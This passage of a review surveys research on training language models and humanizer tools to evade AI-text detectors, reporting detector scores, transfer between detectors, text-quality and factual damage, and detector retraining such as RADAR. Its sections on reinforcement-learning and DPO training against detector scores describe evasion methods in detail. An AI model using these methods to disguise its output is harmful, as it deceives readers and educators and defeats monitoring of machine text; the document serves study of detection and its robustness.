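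Human evaluators judged the evasive text less favourably than GPT-4 did. Nicks and colleagues hired people to compare 182 pairs of passages, one from the original model and one from a model trained against Originality, the strongest commercial detector in their tests. Two people judged each pair. Evaluators preferred the original in 61% of all judgements, a difference far too large to be chance. Both chose the original in 41% of pairs and the evasive text in 19%, and they disagreed about the rest. The human and GPT-4 tests used models trained against different detectors, so their results don't contradict each other outright, but they do show that a language model's rating of fluency is weak evidence that readers will notice no loss.

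When the target was the commercial detector GPTZero, the weakest penalty produced nonsense. One sample begins as the abstract of a neuroimaging paper but shifts to lost British Army battalions at Singapore by the end of its first sentence. GPTZero's AUROC on that model was 0.06, and the model's perplexity on human text rose to 29.8. With the penalty weight β at 0.5 and 5, the samples read like real abstracts, perplexity was 10.0 and 9.5, and the AUROC was 0.14 and 0.16. The model could therefore achieve almost all of the evasion while still writing coherent text.

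These GPTZero figures are hard to reconcile with the same paper's comparison of commercial detectors, where the AUROC is 0.57 both before and after training against GPTZero and the trained model has a perplexity of 9.5. The runs with the lower figures have no untrained model for comparison, so they don't show how far GPTZero's accuracy fell. Comparing these runs with one another still provides good evidence of how the penalty affects the text.

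Nicks and colleagues also tried a classroom setting, with a small chatbot writing stories from prompts. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human stories, Originality caught 89% of the chatbot's stories before training, 32% after one round and 23% after a second. Its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.85 and then 0.71. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it missed about two stories in three at that threshold. Doubling the length of the passages raised RoBERTa-large's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 on the untrained Llama-2, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 on the trained one.

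### Evasion of other detectors

A model trained against one detector may or may not pass another. The table gives part of Nicks and colleagues' results. Log probability and log rank are simple tests of how predictable a text is. DetectGPT rephrases a passage slightly and checks whether the changes lower its probability, as they tend to with machine text.

| Trained against | AUROC of RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base | Log probability | DetectGPT |
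|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Log probability | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Log rank | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| DetectGPT | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Evasion carries over best between detectors built in similar ways. The model trained against RoBERTa-large also got past RoBERTa-base, but DetectGPT caught it as often as before. The model trained against DetectGPT became slightly easier for both RoBERTa classifiers to catch. Originality, a commercial detector, also uses a RoBERTa-like classifier, and its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.69 on the model trained against RoBERTa-large, even though Originality wasn't used in the training.

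Learning to evade the detectors that were easiest to fool generally helped least against other detectors. Training against log probability or the commercial detector Winston lowered the target's AUROC to 0.32 and 0.20, but the median across each set of detectors stayed at 0.74 and 0.78. Nicks and colleagues suggest that a strong detector relies on features that other accurate detectors also use, so a model that learns to avoid them becomes harder to detect in general. By that reasoning, a very low AUROC on one weak detector mostly reflects that detector's quirks. DetectGPT was an exception, as training against it produced both a low AUROC on the target and wide transfer to other detectors.

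In later experiments, too, the choice of target detector mattered. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained one paraphrasing model against RADAR and another against a classifier called MAGE, then tested both on the same collection of machine-generated texts. The RADAR-trained model got 95% of its rewrites past RADAR and 19% past MAGE. The MAGE-trained model got 86% past MAGE and 65% past RADAR. The two models were also trained on different texts, so the detector may not account for the whole gap.

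Training against several detectors gives broader evasion. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a paraphraser against two detectors and tested it on those and two more. The mean AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.43. For Binoculars, an unseen detector that compares perplexities from two language models, AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.055. MAGE, the other unseen detector, kept an AUROC of 0.89, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, it caught 9% of the rewrites, compared with 84% of the original machine texts.

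Binoculars rated the paraphraser's rewrites as more human than real human writing in about 95% of comparisons. Anyone who knew this could reverse its verdicts and have an excellent detector of these particular texts, with an AUROC of 0.945. The paraphraser had made its text less predictable than human writing. Ranganath and Ramesh found that the perplexity of its output, measured with the older model GPT-2, had risen from 27 to 149. A detector that treats predictable text as machine-made is bound to mistake such text for human writing.

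A similar problem affects the guarantee in *Humanizing the Machine*. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a starting model with low scores, some value of β makes the trained model's average reward equal to that of human text. But two distributions can have the same average and still differ. In the example with three types of output, a model that wrote 47% plain and 53% garbled text would average 0.6, the same as a writer who produced only sound, unusual prose. Wang and colleagues also used a small trained model to shift the output of larger ones, and report an average relative fall of 70.4% in AUROC, with the loss of quality kept within a modest limit. Other signs of machine origin can survive, however, and *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) reports stylistic traces of this kind.

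### Human writing as the target

Detectors can fail badly even when the generator isn't trained on their scores. Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues also used DPO in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), but the preferred text in each pair was a real article and the rejected text was the model's own attempt at the same title. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on about 6,000 to 7,000 pairs each, drawn from BBC news and scientific abstracts.

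One round of training lowered the detectors' scores by 5 to 35 percentage points on average. The largest drop was on news articles by Llama. MAGE's F1 score, which penalizes both missed machine texts and false alarms, fell from 0.76 to 0.40 on those articles, and Binoculars' fell from 0.99 to 0.33. A detector that gives every text the same label scores 0.33 on a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts. RADAR, which had been trained on paraphrased text, fell less, from 0.94 to 0.79. Gemma's articles were harder for most detectors to catch even before this round of training, and the round made less difference to them.

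Training did not bring the models' news articles closer to human writing overall. Pedrotti and colleagues measured the distance between the two groups of texts across many features of grammar and vocabulary, and found it was 0.763 before training and 0.764 after. In a second version of the experiment, they picked training pairs that differed most on the ten features most useful for telling the two kinds of text apart. This reduced the distance to 0.714. Yet for Llama's news articles, five of the six detectors tested, all except RADAR, did better against this version than against the first.

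Human raters had to pick the model-written article from each pair. Training made Llama's articles easier for them to spot and Gemma's harder. Most individual raters scored between 40% and 60%, close to chance, and they rarely agreed. Pedrotti and colleagues take the roughly unchanged results as a sign that the text stayed grammatical and coherent, though they acknowledge not testing coherence directly.

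### Looser and tighter penalties

*Residuals of Humanity* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) is the closest study of what the penalty does to the text. Tommasel and Rodriguez entered a competition at the ELOQUENT 2026 lab, where the organisers test teams' generated text on detectors the teams have never seen. They built a substitute for those detectors from a strong entry of the year before, then trained a small Llama chatbot by reinforcement learning with the substitute's human score as the only reward.

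With no penalty, the fully retrained model kept repeating the same tokens. With β at 0.5 or 1, the penalty outweighed the reward and the model learned almost nothing. Two values in between produced usable text. The table compares the models trained with those values to the original chatbot on 66 prompts. For each prompt, the software could make up to ten attempts and keep one that passed.

| | Original chatbot | β = 0.10 | β = 0.05 |
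|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that passed the substitute detector | 1.5% | 80.3% | 98.5% |
| Average length in words | 551 | 434 | 374 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.478 | 0.329 | 0.414 |
| Repeated two-word sequences | 13.8% | 36.1% | 22.3% |

Part of the success came from repeated attempts. With one attempt per prompt, the model trained at β = 0.05 passed 59.1% of the time.

Both trained models wrote shorter, simpler and more repetitive text than the original chatbot. The loss of vocabulary is probably greater than it looks in the table, because shorter texts normally have a higher share of distinct words, yet these were less varied. With the tighter penalty (β = 0.10), the model kept more of its original length than at β = 0.05, but it repeated itself more and passed less often. The KL penalty applies to any change in the model's probabilities, whether or not a reader would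 mind it.

In the competition, the model trained at β = 0.05 came sixth. A version trained with no penalty, in which only a small set of added weights changed, came seventh. Evasion was near-perfect against one detector but middling against others, which Tommasel and Rodriguez attribute to habits that exploited their substitute detector in particular.

### When quality falls

Much of the difference between these results seems to come from how much each model had to change. Nicks and colleagues started with a base model, and many detectors already rate base models' text as fairly human. A small change brought RoBERTa-large down to 0.63, and their quality measures moved only slightly. Tommasel and Rodriguez started with a chatbot that passed on only one of 66 prompts and had to change how it wrote to pass regularly. The studies also differ in detector, model size and method, so this comparison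 is suggestive at best. Comparing runs within each study gives firmer evidence, and in Nicks and colleagues' runs the weakest penalty always produced the worst text.

The result also depends on what else the reward includes. Ranganath and Ramesh gave evasion ten times the weight of preserved meaning, and a language model acting as judge rated the resulting prose 2.5 out of 5, against 3.8 for an ordinary paraphrase. Wang, Shen and colleagues instead set a minimum for similarity to the original. Without the minimum, about 90% of rewrites passed MAGE, and their similarity on a word-by-word measure called BERTScore was 0.80. With it, 73% passed and similarity was 0.86. An ordinary paraphrase scored about 0.85 on similarity and passed 3% of the time. By this measure, a model can learn to evade detection far more often than an ordinary paraphrase does while staying about as close to the original.

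Using a detector's score as a reward can even coincide with slightly better text. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a rewriting system that had other ways to move its output away from typical AI phrasing. Removing the detector reward lowered evasion only from 94.6% to 92.4%, but perplexity rose from about 21 to 26 and similarity to the original fell from 0.928 to 0.921. Because the other methods already achieved most of the evasion, the reward put little pressure on the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

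Most of these measures concern fluency or overall resemblance. BERTScore compares two texts token by token, so a long article with one altered date would still match its original almost everywhere.

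## What rewriting to pass detectors does to a text's content

Well before chatbots, authors were rewriting text to get past automated checks and damaging its content in the process. A plagiarism checker compares a manuscript with earlier texts and reports passages that match. To avoid a match, some scientists ran copied passages through a spinner, a website that replaces words with synonyms from a thesaurus. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) collects the strange expressions that this seems to have produced.

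A spinner replaces words one at a time, but many technical terms mean something that their separate words do not. "Random forest", the name of a classification method, became "arbitrary timberland". "Artificial intelligence" became "counterfeit consciousness", and "signal to noise" became "flag to clamor". When Cabanac and colleagues gave the correct terms to a spinner called Spinbot, it returned the same kind of phrases.

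Some papers also had facts wrong. One paper on logistics expanded CNN, short for convolutional neural network, to "Cable News Network", and turned the parcel company UPS into "Uninterruptible Power Supply". Another, supposedly about nursing after heart-valve surgery, contained a garbled description of a water-leak detector. In the original, a probe's resistance falls below a few hundred kilohms when it gets wet, but the paper gives the value as "less than one hundred, reduced to several kilo-ohms".

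Rewriting can also keep the numbers but lose their meaning. The logistics paper reused an abstract that reported how accurately software classified tweets about banking, football, telecoms and retail, and then overall. All five percentages reappear in the altered version, but the last two have merged into "74.60 percent of the absolute of the 63.68 percent for retail". Readers can no longer make out the main finding, that the software did better on tweets from a single sector than on general ones.

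Text altered to get past one check can do worse on another. OpenAI's classifier for GPT-2 output gave the original water-leak passage a 4% chance of being machine-written and the altered version 88%.

### How many papers contain tortured phrases

In 2021, Cabanac and colleagues estimated that one journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, had accepted about 500 questionable articles. They based the estimate mostly on how quickly the journal had accepted the articles, and did not read every one. Their early searches of major databases found several thousand papers with tortured phrases. CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre, reports 416 articles with at least two known tortured phrases in 2018, 638 in 2019, 1,135 in 2020 and more than 1,500 in 2021, out of nearly 6 million articles published that year.

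More recent counts come from the Problematic Paper Screener, a tool Cabanac and others built to search the literature for such phrases. In *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct in Proceedings*, Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac report that it flagged 20,066 articles from 344 publishers, dated 2005 to 2024. At one engineering conference in January 2024, 260 of the 324 papers contained nonsensical text, with an average of 11 tortured phrases each.

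A single tortured phrase is weak evidence because many such phrases have ordinary uses. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* lists "brain organization" as a possible disguise for "neural network", but neuroscientists also write about the organization of the brain. Swart and colleagues therefore counted an article only if it had at least five phrases or a person had judged it problematic. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues checked 200 results from one publisher's journals and still found 48 false positives, which they traced to the database's indexing and the screener's queries. The list of phrases has also grown from 550 to more than 8,000, so later totals partly reflect a wider search.

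Publishers are still retracting these papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers, including one that called smart grids "savvy lattices". Chatbots probably didn't produce the phrases. In Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*, Cabanac says his team could reproduce them with Spinbot but not with large language models. Humanizers built on language models write more fluently, so their errors are harder to notice.

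### Checking facts in humanized text

Wang and colleagues looked for such errors in the output of 11 commercial humanizers. They used the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard that runs the tools on fixed source texts every month. In that round, each tool rewrote 33 texts by six AI models, including essays, blog posts, marketing copy, business e-mails and news articles, for a total of 363 rewrites.

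A program extracted three types of detail from each source text and looked for them in the rewrite. It compared numbers and dates by value, so "$1.9 billion" matched "1,900 million". For the name of a person or organisation, it accepted a surname or a standard acronym. Any passage of three or more words in quotation marks had to reappear word for word, apart from case and punctuation. A detail counted as altered if it was different or missing. Rounding a number counted as an alteration, but dropping a word such as "nearly" did not.

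Only 20 of the 33 texts contained any such detail. Each tool altered at least one detail in 35% to 65% of those 20. In the September round, which used different source texts, the range was 19% to 50%.

Much of this came from quotations. Across the 11 tools combined, the rewrites altered about 90% of quoted passages, compared with 12% of numbers and 14% of names. But only six of the source texts contained quotations, with 15 passages in all. Six of the passages were statements by named people in two news articles, and changing their words makes the quotation false. The other nine, none of them reported speech, included placeholder text in a cover-letter template and sample lines for requesting a promotion, which may be harmless to change.

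Without the quoted passages, 19 documents remained, and the tools altered a number or name in 11% to 58% of them, depending on the tool. Ten of the 11 tools did so in more than 20%. The source texts had only about four numbers and names each, and a longer article would give a tool more chances to make a mistake. If a tool altered each number or name independently at the average rate of about 13%, an article with 20 of them would have a 6% chance of keeping them all unchanged. The alterations clustered in certain documents, so the chance would probably be somewhat higher.

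With only 20 documents per tool, the figures are imprecise. The highest rate, 65%, has a 95% interval of 43% to 82%, and the lowest, 35%, has an interval of 18% to 57%. These intervals overlap, so the audit can't reliably rank the tools. Wang and colleagues also had no human annotators to validate the program. They first compared its results with a list of alterations drawn up by the AI assistant that had written the program, and the two agreed closely. A different AI system then checked 20 pairs of texts. It agreed with 26 of the program's 31 flags and found two alterations the program had missed. Some of the disagreement was about exact conversions, such as "two decades" to "twenty years", which the program counted as changes.

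The program can also miss serious errors, because it checks whether a value is present but not what the value describes. One source advised readers to "rest 2–3 days before the event", and the rewrite told them to "take it easy the day before". The program counted the 2 as kept because "a second ride" appeared elsewhere in the text. It would also have passed all five percentages in the garbled abstract about tweets. The audit checks only whether a rewrite matches its source, and the sources may contain errors because AI models wrote them.

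An open humanizer with 12 billion parameters preserved numbers and names much better than the commercial tools did. Wang and colleagues ran four released versions of it on passages based on text from US federal agencies. These passages averaged about seven checkable details each, compared with fewer than five in the commercial test. All four versions kept at least 97% of numbers and nearly 99% of names. They altered at least one detail in 12% to 19% of the passages, or 6% to 11% if quotations are excluded. They were instructed to leave every quotation unchanged, but they reworded 67% to 78% of the quotations, most of which were statements by named people. The commercial tools worked on different texts, so these results don't show how much better the open model would do in a direct comparison.

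### Why similarity scores miss a changed number

The leaderboard uses its own measure, embedding similarity, to check whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

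Many embedding models produce this vector by averaging the vectors of a text's tokens. Suppose an article has 300 tokens, each with a vector of length 1, and the average has length 0.5. Changing "2019" to "2021" replaces one vector. Even if the new vector pointed in the opposite direction, the average would move by only 2/300, or about 0.007, and the similarity would stay above 0.999. The actual change is likely to be smaller, because years appear in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors.

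A careful paraphrase could change 200 of the tokens and keep every fact, yet score lower than this near copy with the wrong year. In real models, each token's vector also depends on the words around it, so changing one token can affect the vectors of others. But these models mainly learn to recognise a text's subject, and changing one year in an article leaves its subject the same.

A high similarity score is therefore good evidence that a rewrite hasn't changed the subject, but weak evidence that its facts are the same.

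### No reliable link between evasion and altered facts

If getting past detectors requires damaging the content, the tools that evade best should also alter the content most. Before the main analysis, Wang and colleagues predicted in writing that evasion and the share of details kept would have a Spearman's rank correlation of −0.5 or stronger, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. This correlation is −1 when the tools' ranking on one measure is the exact reverse of their ranking on the other, and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

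The result was −0.46, with an interval of −0.65 to 0.08, so the prediction failed. The table lists the tools from most to least evasive. A tool's human score is the average probability that its output was written by a human, according to seven commercial detectors.

| Tool | Human score | Documents with any alteration | Documents with an altered number or name | Details altered, out of 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
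| WriteHuman | 0.96 | 65% | 58% | 36 |
| UndetectedGPT | 0.87 | 35% | 21% | 21 |
| CleverHumanizer | 0.81 | 50% | 37% | 26 |
| AIHumanize | 0.79 | 65% | 47% | 28 |
| GPTInf | 0.79 | 45% | 26% | 24 |
| HIX Bypass | 0.77 | 35% | 11% | 14 |
| SuperHumanizer | 0.74 | 35% | 21% | 18 |
| SmartHumanizer | 0.69 | 40% | 26% | 23 |
| StealthGPT | 0.60 | 55% | 53% | 33 |
| ReHumanize | 0.18 | 45% | 21% | 18 |
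| Undetectable AI | 0.13 | 55% | 32% | 18 |

WriteHuman fits the prediction, since it evaded detectors best and altered the most details. StealthGPT altered nearly as many but was well below average at evasion. HIX Bypass altered the fewest and still scored 0.77 on evasion. Undetectable AI, which offers refunds when a detector flags its output, rarely got past these detectors but altered something in more than half of the documents.

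The data don't rule out a trade-off, because the interval includes fairly strong negative correlations as well as zero. The interval reflects uncertainty about the source texts only, since Wang and colleagues resampled the texts but kept the same 11 tools. With so few tools, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.62 in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a moderate trade-off could easily go undetected.

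A second test compared the four versions of the open model, which run from full size to heavily compressed. Wang and colleagues predicted that the smaller versions would keep fewer details and evade detectors more often. The share of details kept fell from 97.2% to 96.4%, and the share of rewrites that passed stayed between 73% and 75%. Since the versions hardly differed in evasion, this test had little chance of showing a trade-off.

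### Fluency and predictability

Humanizers can also make a text worse to read. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), who all work for the detector company Pangram, examined several samples from each of 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. They sorted the tools by fluency and faithfulness to the original, ignoring how well the tools evaded detection.

Eight tools largely kept the tone and complexity of the original. Four kept the message but lowered the quality, for example by turning university-level prose into something closer to middle-school writing. The remaining seven often distorted the meaning or added nonsense. The additions included a made-up citation to "Westwood, 2013", a row of question marks in brackets and the fragment "CGSizeMake pp 18-23".

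Masrour and colleagues then used the fluency test of Nicks and colleagues, asking GPT-4o to choose between the original and the rewrite in 25 pairs for each humanizer. If the two were equally good, it would choose the rewrite about 50% of the time. It did so 26% of the time for the best group of humanizers, 15% for the middle group and 3% for the worst. GPT-4o may be biased towards the chatbot style that humanizers try to remove, so the difference between the rewrites and the originals is less certain than the differences between the groups.

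Tools that replace words with synonyms tended to keep each sentence's basic content, though they sometimes chose the wrong word. Tools built on language models produced text that read better but strayed further from the original, and some rewrote whole paragraphs or added or omitted sentences.

Two studies suggest that a reader can't judge a rewrite's accuracy from how well it reads. Masrour and colleagues put StealthGPT in their best group and put HIX Bypass in their worst because some of HIX Bypass's output had dense patches of nonsense. In the later audit by Wang and colleagues, StealthGPT altered a number or name in 10 of 19 documents, while HIX Bypass did so in only two. This is not a direct comparison, because vendors had time to change their products in the 21 months between the studies.

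*EASE* (Zhou, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured what evading detectors does to text when there is no rewriting step. Its method changes how a language model selects words as it writes and does not use detector scores. Three models were given the openings of Wikipedia passages to continue. With Qwen3-8B, the method cut the share of output that five detectors caught from 66% to 34% on average, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human text.

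| Model | Perplexity, ordinary output | Perplexity, evasive output | Two-word overlap with the real text, ordinary | Two-word overlap, evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2 | 7.8 | 0.120 | 0.112 |
| Llama3-8B | 4.3 | 9.7 | 0.128 | 0.115 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 6.0 | 10.9 | 0.131 | 0.118 |

Perplexity roughly doubled. Overlap with the human-written continuation fell slightly, though overlap in single words barely changed. Zhou and colleagues calculated perplexity with the same model that wrote the text, so a method that makes the model choose less likely words raises perplexity almost by definition. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the text is worse, because human writing is also less predictable to a model than the model's own output. Neither perplexity nor overlap measures whether the statements are true.

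With a milder form of the method, Qwen3-8B's perplexity was only 5.2, but the detectors still caught 49% of its output. For this method, at least, text that evaded the detectors more often was also less predictable.

### Rewriting and the pressure to evade

Any rewrite can introduce errors, even one that isn't meant to avoid detection. To measure how many more errors evasion adds, researchers need to compare humanized text with an ordinary paraphrase of the same source. Wang and colleagues didn't include an ordinary paraphraser, so their audit can't show how many of the altered details were due to evasion.

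Spinbot, which rewrites text by swapping in synonyms, would turn "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness" whatever the user's purpose, so the error comes from its crude method. Authors used that method to evade plagiarism checkers, and perhaps left the errors in for the same reason, since putting the usual terms back would have restored some of the matching text.

Most wrong numbers and names in humanized text may also come from careless rewriting. If detectors respond mainly to style, changing a date should do little to help a text pass. The open humanizer's results support this view. It kept nearly all numbers and names, and an average of about three-quarters of its rewrites fell below the detection thresholds across four detectors. The two least evasive commercial tools also altered many details, but this is weaker evidence because vendors design these tools to evade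 detection, and a failed attempt can still distort the text.

The evidence that evasion itself does harm is stronger for prose quality. In Ranganath and Ramesh's experiment, a language model rated evasive paraphrases well below ordinary ones. Masrour and colleagues also trained their own humanizer, using only those rewrites from the best group of tools that had fooled their detector. GPT-4o preferred its output to the original 14% of the time, compared with 26% for the best group as a whole. This may be because rewrites that fool a detector are less fluent than others, or because the new humanizer imitated the tools poorly. Under much stronger pressure to evade detection, a model can over-optimise the detector's score and produce nonsense, as one version of Llama-2 did when trained against GPTZero.

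Rewriting can also change a text without making it harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues tested several paraphrasing methods, some designed for evasion, on output from Qwen3-8B. Perplexity rose from 4.2 to between 9.9 and 15.2. The detector RoBERTa-large caught 58% to 62% of the paraphrases, compared with 54% of the original output, although some other detectors caught fewer.

A clearer test of factual accuracy would be to have one model rewrite the same documents twice, once to paraphrase them and once to pass a detector, and then check the details in both versions. If the error rates were similar, vendors could probably correct most of the mistakes by fact-checking the rewrites, without making the text easier to detect.

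## How detectors are retrained against evasion, and who is ahead

Once a humanizer is on sale, a detector company can subscribe to it and train on its output. Masrour and colleagues did this at Pangram, using as much text as a basic one-month subscription to each tool allowed. They measured how well a detector identified humanized text it had not trained on, retrained the detector, and then built a new humanizer to attack it.

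The original detector was a 12-billion-parameter language model adapted to classify text. Its human examples dated from before 2022. For each one, a chatbot wrote a counterpart on the same topic and of about the same length, so that the detector could not rely on either to tell them apart. On student essays, this detector caught all the ordinary AI text and wrongly flagged almost no human essays, but it missed more than a quarter of the humanized text.

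To retrain the detector, Masrour and colleagues ran human documents and their AI counterparts through the eight better humanizers. They still labelled the rewritten human documents "human". A humanizer leaves traces in whatever it rewrites, and this labelling made the detector less likely to treat those traces as evidence of AI. The table gives the results at each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | AI essays caught | Humanized AI essays caught | Human essays wrongly flagged |
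|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Retrained on the eight better humanizers | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |
| Retrained on all the humanizers | 100% | 98.9% | 6.0% |
| GPTZero, for comparison | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |

Retraining removed most of the misses but raised false alarms about 12-fold, from about 3 per 1,000 human essays with the original detector to 34 with the retrained one. When Masrour and colleagues set both detectors to flag 5% of human essays, the original caught 95.7% of the humanized text and the retrained one 98.3%. Most of the gain at the default settings therefore came from the retrained detector being more likely to label any text machine-made, and Pangram could have achieved much of it by lowering the original detector's threshold.

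The retrained detector still caught 93.2% of the new humanizer's output at the default threshold. The attack was fairly mild, because the humanizer imitated a fixed set of past successes and never trained on fresh scores from the detector. Nicks and colleagues had much more success evading Originality with two rounds of training guided by its scores.

### Spam filters and the cost of disguise

E-mail went through a similar contest two decades earlier. Simple statistical spam filters worked well until spammers began adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated this as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own costs.

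In the experiments, the filter gains 1 point for every correct verdict and loses 1 for every spam message it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the version of the game. The model can also deduct points for measuring each feature of a message, though for e-mail this deduction is close to zero. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses points for every change, with 1 point deducted per added word in the simplest version.

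The filter, a type known as naive Bayes, scores each word by the logarithm of how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer gains 20 points if the message gets through but loses points for changing it. The spammer therefore looks for the changes that keep the total from passing the threshold and lose the fewest points, and makes them only if the loss is less than 20. Suppose each added word, such as "syntax", lowers the total by 1.5 and loses the spammer 1 point. A message that scores 6 above the threshold needs four added words, so the spammer gives up 4 points to gain 20. A message 36 above the threshold would need 24 words, which would lose more points than the spammer would gain, so the spammer sends it unchanged.

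Dalvi and colleagues then adapted the filter to counter the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, the improved filter works out which spam messages a spammer would have disguised as exactly this one, and includes their probabilities when estimating how likely the message is to be spam. They tested it on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics list. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set at 10 points, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when the spammer made no changes and all 481 when the spammer could add words. The improved filter missed 93 when the spammer could add words, and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

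The filter recovered so completely partly because it could calculate exactly what the spammer would do. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it. Anyone can learn about a commercial text detector by paying for scores. Xu and colleagues scored about 100,000 passages with Pangram for their experiments, which would have cost around $5,000 at list prices.

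The game fits machine text fairly well if the penalty for a change includes any damage to the content. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer won't alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells the product. A student whose teacher reads closely has a similar reason to limit changes. A firm that publishes articles only to attract search traffic may lose nothing if rewriting changes a date, so it can rewrite more heavily.

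When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, the two never reached a stable state. Words that looked innocent in one round appeared in so much spam that the retrained filter no longer treated them as innocent. The spammer then dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again.

The coin-flipping generator overshot in the same way. Joint training limits such swings with small, alternating updates, but nobody can make competing companies update this way. Detector companies and humanizer vendors make large changes between releases, and an article may be checked by a detector that didn't exist when it was written. The two sides also know less about each other than in joint training, since a humanizer vendor usually sees only the detector's score and not its gradients. A detector also has to catch text from many sources at once, including chatbots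 whose developers have no interest in evasion.

### RADAR

RADAR moved the contest back into a single laboratory, where both sides could update together. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, used three language models: one to write the machine text, a paraphraser to disguise it and a detector to judge it. Only the paraphraser and the detector changed during training, which went as follows:

1. The writing model continued the first 30 tokens of 160,000 human-written web documents, up to a limit of 200 tokens. This gave each human text a machine counterpart.
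2. The paraphraser rewrote a batch of the machine texts.
3. The detector estimated the probability that each rewrite was human. The paraphraser received this as its reward, and reinforcement learning made its high-scoring rewrites more likely. A small extra term encouraged variety.
4. The detector trained on the human texts, the original machine texts and the rewrites.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeated until the detector's AUROC on separate validation texts stopped improving, and Hu and colleagues kept the best version.

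In step 4 there are twice as many machine texts as human ones, so each kind of machine text gets half the weight. If D is the detector's probability that a text is human, the quantity it minimises is the average of

−log D(human) − ½ log(1 − D(original)) − ½ log(1 − D(rewrite))

Hu and colleagues repeated the training with eight different writing models. The table gives AUROCs averaged over these models and four collections of text.

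| Detector | Original machine text | Rewritten by RADAR's paraphraser | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| DetectGPT | 0.867 | 0.159 | 0.434 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |

RADAR gave up a little accuracy on unaltered text and in return lost none when the text was rewritten by GPT-3.5, which was not used in its training. That robustness has lasted. *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from the public leaderboard of RAID, a large collection of machine text with and without deliberate alterations. RADAR's AUROC on RAID is 0.82 with or without the alterations.

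RADAR is mostly less accurate on text from newer chatbots. In *DetectZoo* (2026), it averaged 0.90 on ChatGPT text, 0.89 on GPT-4 text and 0.82 on Claude 3 text. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports 0.80 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li and colleagues measured 0.76 on text from four recent models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests used different kinds of text, so the figures don't form a clear trend. In *ARB* (2026), RADAR still caught 67% of directly generated text at a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts.

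RADAR does worse on unfamiliar human writing, which it often flags as machine-written. At its default threshold, it flagged 52% of the human essays in Masrour and colleagues' test. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) set the threshold so that RADAR flagged 1% of human documents. When the human documents were cut to 50 words, RADAR flagged 61% of them. The paraphraser used in RADAR's training disguised only machine text, so the detector was trained on new kinds of machine writing but not on new kinds of human writing.

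### New chatbots as a moving target

A detector can also fall behind when nobody is trying to evade it. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, took 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT. They had each abstract rewritten by 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

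Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. But when a new model comes out, a detector company usually has only older versions to train on. Detectors trained on the same developer's earlier versions still caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the first open model in Meta's Muse family. For Meta's previous model, they had caught more than 99%.

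These failures correlated with changes in vocabulary. Nakajima and Mizuno measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of each pair of versions. A detector trained on one version caught less of the other's text when the divergence was larger (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from the nearest earlier model by the same developer.

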